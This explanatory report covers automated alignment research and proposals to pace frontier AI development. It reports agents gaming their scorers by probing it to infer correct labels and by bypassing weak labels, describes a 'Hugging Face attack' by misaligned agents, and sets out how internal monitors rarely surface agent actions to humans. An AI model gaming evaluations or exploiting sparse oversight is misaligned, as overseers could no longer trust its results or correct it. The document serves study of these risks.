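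The team never built this system. Both leaders left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic and still considers the goal "much easier" than having people align a superintelligence directly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help develop their successors can help alignment researchers in the same way. OpenAI wants its planned automated researcher to work on alignment too.

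A shortage of people is one reason for these plans. Transformer estimates that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and that the number was still only about 600 in 2025.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026), describes the general form of such a plan and criticizes it.

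1. Developers build agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. The agents help to gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and they do more of the research with each generation.
3. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for the research.

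Some alignment work is much easier to automate than the rest. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes three kinds: empirical research, which uses experiments to find what improves a given measure; conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it; and direct work on making a particular system more aligned, such as checking its training data. He expects AI to become good at empirical alignment research and capability research together, because they need almost the same skills. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no clear signal of progress.

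### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), the first large experiment, gave AI agents an empirical problem with a clear score. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion weights and the strong one 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The weak model made many mistakes, so the agents had to find a way for the strong model to learn from its labels without copying its errors.

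The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's labels recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, so it scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Each agent worked separately but could read the others' findings and copy their code. They did better when people gave each one a different, loosely described direction; without that, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

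The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than the two people did. The agents could also submit answers to the scorer as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They used the chat task for the main result because it was harder to cheat on.

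The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. One of the top methods had scored very high on small models, so Wen and colleagues tried it on a deployed model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they had not adapted the method well enough.

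### Ten alignment failures

Other agents have worked on misbehaviour that developers want to remove. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a larger system on ten failures, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and leaking private information.

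For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agents then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents were not allowed to train it on text that they or any stronger model had written. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose their next method.

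The score is the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. If a method closes 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is only 30%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent cannot succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

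The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Each of these methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the researchers' simulated conversations.

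Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The deception figures in the last row come from Anthropic's summary.

| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failures covered | 7 | 10 |
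| Time allowed | Up to 8 hours per idea | Up to 48 hours per failure |
| Chance to learn from results | None | After every attempt |
| Methods scored per failure | About 4 | About 150 |
| Cost per hour | $150 | About $4 per agent, without the training chips |
| Share of the deception gap closed | 20% | 85% |

Even if the agents' ideas were no better on average than the researchers', the best of 150 would probably beat the best of four. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the results, not as a direct test of ability. The low cost of each attempt is still an advantage, because no laboratory could afford to have experienced researchers try 150 methods for every problem.

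Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from made no clear difference. Human directions did help in the nine-agent study, but those directions were loose and helped mainly by keeping the agents from all trying the same thing.

The researchers first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the method depends on people knowing a failure well enough to measure it in several ways. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models normally undergo.

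### Alignment research that looks right and is wrong

Capability researchers can train a model, check its score and adjust. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers lack an equivalent signal, because they cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People can be consistently wrong in these judgments, and an agent trained on their approval can learn the same mistakes.

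Training for approval can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose agents produce 20 proposals a month, half of them flawed, and reviewers approve every sound one. If reviewers also approve one in ten flawed proposals, 1 of the 11 approved proposals is flawed. If the agents learn to make flawed proposals more convincing, so that reviewers approve half of them, 5 of the 15 approved proposals are flawed.

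AI agents may also make some mistakes unlike those that people make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Studies that are each carried out correctly can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing that a model is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that defeats every study, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 1 in 10. AI agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and they may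 produce too many studies for anyone to check which assumptions the studies have in common.

In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because a developer that wrongly believes a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error. This is less of a problem for current models, whose failures, including the Hugging Face attack, have mostly been recoverable. The problem grows as models become more capable of hiding failures or causing irreversible harm.

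A good alignment score can also become misleading once agents optimise for it. Cotton-Barratt points out that developers may be better at choosing a sensible training process than at measuring its results. If so, using the process they think is best could produce a better-aligned model than picking whichever model scores highest.

### A tenfold speed-up

If verification takes human judgment that AI cannot speed up, the same AI will accelerate the two kinds of research by different amounts. Suppose AI cannot speed up 10% of capability research and 40% of alignment research, and makes the rest of each ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the totals are

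1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3 for capability, and

1/(0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2 for alignment.

Work that used to take 100 months would now take 19 months for capability and 46 for alignment. Faster AI would make the difference larger:

| Speed-up of the part AI can do | Capability research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 9.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Unlimited | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |

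These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The 10% for capability research may be much too low, because AI cannot remove the wait for large experiments. If the share were 50%, speeding up the rest tenfold would make capability research only 1.8 times as fast overall, which is less than the gain for alignment in this example. The ten-failure study needed only half an hour on one chip for each training run, so some alignment research may depend less on computing power than capability research does.

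However, the experiments that need few resources are probably the easy ones. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers would need many such runs to measure them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability", despite their own agents' success.

### Flaws that pass between generations

In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of agents helps align the next and judge whether it is safe. A flaw in one generation could therefore affect both the next generation's training and the tests that should reveal the problem.

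Whether flaws build up depends on how many of them each generation removes. Suppose a model passes on a share *p* of its flaws, after all checks and corrections, and each new generation adds *d* flaws of its own. The next model then has

*p* × (flaws of the current model) + *d*.

If *d* is 2 and *p* is 0.5, a chain that starts without flaws goes to 2, 3 and 3.5, and never exceeds 4. If *p* is 1.1, because flawed models make the problem worse as they train their successors, the chain goes to 2, 4.2 and 6.6, and reaches about 32 in the tenth generation. So alignment does not have to be passed down perfectly, as long as the checks remove flaws faster than the flaws spread.

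A language model can pass a trait to another model through training data that has no obvious connection with the trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency to give harmful answers, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these sequences acquired the trait too, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A model from a new pretraining run may therefore be less likely to acquire its predecessor's traits this way than a new version built on the same base model.

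Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing whether one generation of models can align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on simulated conversations covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

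The result is encouraging for a commercial-scale model, but the 65% comes from the kind of test that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, and it covers only the ten failures. Opus 4.8 was also only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The experiment did not measure whether the model picked up any of Sonnet 5's flaws. The winning examples came from simple templates and public datasets, which were probably less likely to spread such flaws than long texts written by Sonnet 5.

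Flaws could also spread through the measures that agents optimise for. People currently design most of these measures, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing their own. A mistake in an agent-designed measure would affect all later research that relies on it. Developers can reduce this risk by having people, or models with different training, check the measures independently.

Cotton-Barratt suggests that an AI could improve its own alignment if it was honest with itself and cared enough about being aligned, even if its values were not yet very good. Its changes would tend to make it better aligned, which would keep *p* below one. But developers would have to know that the first system was good enough to start this process, and a system that was not good enough could become less aligned.

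Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, thinks this relies too much on the starting point. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, and everything afterwards would depend on how well they did it. He welcomes help from AI but doubts that people can do this last step properly while they understand so little about where recursive self-improvement would lead.

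### Checking instead of inventing

People can supervise an AI that is better at research than they are if they can check ideas they could not have found. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the nine agents' methods took them far less time than coming up with the methods would have. But the methods already had scores, so the researchers did not have to judge from the ideas alone whether the methods worked. They also expect ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to make their work understandable.

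For problems without a score, Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents whose work people cannot easily check. One is to train them on related tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim until the dispute comes down to a single point that a person can check. Neither approach is ready for overall safety judgments. Researchers cannot tell whether a skill has carried over if they cannot grade the harder task, and debate does not provide a way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error.

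Researchers could measure how well such methods work before relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing them with questions that experts can answer but non-experts cannot. Non-experts would supervise an agent using a new oversight method, and experts would then grade the results. Another group could have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers to see which errors reviewers miss.

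Much useful alignment work already has a measurable result, as the ten failures show. If agents took over that work, people could spend more time on problems that need judgment. This would reduce the bottleneck even if AI never learned to do conceptual research. It would help less if nobody had yet built tests for the most dangerous failures.

### Keeping people in the cycle

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, propose designing AI to do research with people instead of replacing them, which they call "co-improvement". Developers would build benchmarks and training data for collaboration skills, as they have for coding. These skills would cover the whole research process, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors and developing safety methods.

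Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster than fully autonomous self-improvement because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer because people could follow the research and redirect it at each step. Their paper argues a position and reports no experiments. One of its examples is also doubtful. They argue that jailbreaks succeed because models are not capable enough to recognise them, but Ren and colleagues found that the more capable chat models in their 2024 study tended to be slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks.

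Collaboration between AI and people could still be valuable, as the tenfold example shows. If people do 40% of alignment research at their current speed, even infinitely fast agents could make the whole only 2.5 times as fast. If AI did its 60% ten times as fast and also helped people do their 40% twice as fast, alignment research would become about 3.8 times as fast (1/(0.06 + 0.2)).

But capability research would benefit from the same help, and a developer that removed people from it altogether might go even faster. People may also stay in the process but have little influence over it. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, he argues, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that insists its even more capable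 successor is safe. Weston and Foerster hope that AI will improve people's own abilities enough to keep their role in these decisions meaningful, but they offer no evidence that it can.

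## Proposals to match the pace of development to safety

If AI comes to do most of the research, people can keep a meaningful role only if development is slow enough for them to carry it out. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were both arguing that companies should slow down for this reason. Developers had already adopted a more limited approach, promising stronger precautions once AI-driven research reaches a level they define in advance.

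### The thresholds developers set

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach its threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the company's pace, so that it makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate. The doubling counts only if AI could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of it and if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling staff productivity is not enough, because the company's progress would rise by less.

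The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level above the "High" level that GPT-6.2 Astra reached. A model reaches it by fully automating AI research, or by sustaining for several months a pace at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a level for AI that has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, but it gives no number. A higher level covers AI that could, at a comparable cost, do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

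These thresholds are far apart. A company that had doubled its pace because of AI could exceed Anthropic's threshold while moving at less than half the speed that OpenAI defines as "Critical".

Anthropic's plans for its threshold concern security and oversight more than speed. It wants to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports that outsiders review. A related goal was to find more jailbreaks internally than the hundreds of participants in its bug-bounty programme do. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this as completed in October, almost three months early, after a comparison on its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following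 them alone.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi doubts that thresholds bind companies much. He expects a laboratory to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has not technically crossed one. If he is right, the company's judgment matters more than the threshold's definition.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

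In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models up to 15 July. The public version put AI's speedup of research at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group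 says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR calculated from figures in the private report that the factor was 1.97. At that pace, a company's progress in one year falls about 11 days short of two years' worth. No existing measurement is nearly that precise. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' November assessment that the company had now crossed it.

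Anthropic's position changed within days. On 2 November, in an amendment to its stock-market filing, it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and admitted that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened. On 9 November, it reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

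These statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's policy allows it to count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. This is a sensible precaution, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over. But outsiders can't easily check a decision based on forecasts. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it had redacted forecasts of this kind from METR's assessment.

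### Tracking automation directly

A developer can get an earlier warning by measuring how much of the research AI does. In September, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working alone). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached this level in 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

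The same release shows how little of the agents' work people review. About 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in August. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, but only about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two in every 1,000 records. Together, these figures imply that people saw about one record in every one to two million. Anthropic's staff can look at other records, but in practice they rely on AI to decide which ones to review.

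Anthropic also estimated that, in one week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. The higher share is a mildly encouraging sign about whether safety work benefits from automation as much as capability work does, but a single week cannot show a trend, and some safety work depends more on people than on computing power.

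Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures. There is no standard method for producing them yet, and a company that uses AI to rate AI's work may get unreliable ratings. Like the share of code that AI writes, the index also does not measure the pace of development.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard each model, and having outsiders confirm they have done so, without halting training altogether.

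Pachocki, at OpenAI, holds a similar view. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki wants AI to advance only as fast as confidence in its safety allows. He would combine continued development with coordinated slowdowns, and expects mandatory standards to replace voluntary commitments. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now and use the time to build the security and governance they would need to slow down more sharply later.

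On 30 November, Amodei turned his plan into principles for a law that would apply only to companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out:

- Companies would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
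- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help improve later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block models above certain capability levels if safety had not improved to match. Amodei gives no values for these levels, and prefers them to limits on computing power.

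Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day waiting period on its own models. Amodei describes it as an experiment that the company may extend.

### What a waiting period does to the loop

Burtsev's limit on how fast a loop can accelerate, ln(*N*)/τ, gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.5 further improvements, and the waiting period is simply added to the delay before a new model helps with research. The shortest time in which the extra progress can double is then:

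| Delay before any waiting period | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 months | 2.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 6 months | 10.3 months | 11.0 months | 15.3 months |

The wait has the largest effect on a fast loop, which is the kind Amodei fears most. Two weeks would add little to a loop that already takes six months. The real effect would probably be smaller than in the table, because older models could keep doing research in the meantime and the wait might overlap with tests the company would have run anyway.

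Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But inserting a control rod weakens the reaction, whereas in this model a waiting period leaves the strength of the loop unchanged. It only slows the loop, much as delayed neutrons slowed the doubling in Fermi's reactor enough for people to respond. A waiting period therefore gives people more time to respond to a self-sustaining loop but does not stop it.

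### What the extra time could buy

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive people in any significant way, and researchers would have learned little about later systems by studying them. He argues that today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

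The same reasoning can be used against him, because if the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal the problems of 2026, those of 2026 may be too weak to reveal the problems of superintelligence. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar objection to a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), arguing that alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable models. A waiting period partly answers this objection, because it lets safety researchers use the new model before capability researchers can. Most published safety papers do not need a frontier model anyway.

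Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and used the time to work on security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Anthropic was also revising its training environments and data to improve alignment. The security fixes are the only quantified result. They make a model harder to steal, but whether the next model is better aligned will be known only after Anthropic has trained it.

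In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi raises the more basic objection that although Amodei promises to stop if he ever concludes that Anthropic cannot build AI safely, he does not explain why he thinks it can or how he would find out that it couldn't.

Belrose also argued that a pause could end in a sudden jump, because computing power would keep accumulating. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year and it skips a year of training, its next run can be four times as large as the one it skipped. That would raise its score on the Epoch index by about 9 points in a single step, with no intermediate model to learn from. By the same calculation, a six-week delay would lead to a jump of about 1 point. Since Amodei doesn't want to limit computing power, his plan would have to prevent a large jump by blocking models whose capability had advanced faster than their safety.

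Slowing AI development also delays its benefits. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still considers it reckless to build AI too fast. Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes, which nobody has reliably estimated.

### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a competitor. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with it, The Indian Express reports. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. ETV Bharat reported that month that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over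 safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can slow down without an agreement, but it doesn't show that every company would.

Support for pacing has not ended the competition either. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google executive who spoke in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement.

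WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over Chinese models. If American companies accepted a 90-day wait for every generation and Chinese companies did not, the lead could disappear within a few generations, although each wait would delay only research on the next model.

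In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants to protect the American lead with chip export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Zvi considers the lead more secure than Amodei does, and asks whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei opposes a pause only because other countries might get ahead, or would oppose one even without that risk.

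A law could bind all the American companies at once. Amodei argues that it must, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, replies that this makes the regulator a single point of failure. He also fears that rules written for companies with large legal teams will protect those companies from new competitors. Exempting smaller developers reduces the burden on them, but only until they reach the frontier.

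### Evaluators inside companies

Companies are more likely to slow down if they can see their rivals slowing down too. Amodei therefore proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees for as long as a company is at the frontier. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Regulators already do something similar by placing supervisors inside banks. In September, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI followed.

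METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a separate project, but they show what evaluators can achieve. METR obtained evidence that benchmarks of public models could not provide, and it challenged the company's account of its own threshold. It could not publish much of that evidence, and in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish argues that publishing it could have increased the risks that worry METR. An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting confidentially to a regulator, though the public would still have to trust them both.

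Zvi says the companies have given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. He also worries that companies will comply with rules only on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another for its own decisions.

Some of Amodei's rules would be hard to check even with full access. An evaluator could confirm from computing records that nobody had used a new model for 60 days, but safety work is exempt, and someone would have to decide whether research that advances both safety and capabilities qualifies. Capability levels are also harder to verify than the number of chips a company owns, especially if models can recognise tests.

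Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei said it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nvidia and Meta signed it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so companies that disagree about slowing down can still agree to some outside scrutiny.

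### What the pauses of 2026 changed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in August. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Within a week of restarting that run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. After another incident on 20 September, it announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

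Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had forced it. The company also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies had continued to release frontier models since September and had explained that they meant to moderate the pace, not stop.

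The pauses led OpenAI to introduce stricter isolation and internet restrictions for its agents, and Anthropic to move people from capability research to safety. The pauses also showed that a leading company can hold back a model or a training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

No public evidence shows that they slowed capability progress overall. In October, METR still estimated Anthropic's pace at about double the old rate. Small-scale research at the company continued during the delay to pretraining. That delay began only after METR finished its investigation, so its effect may not appear in capability scores until well into 2027.
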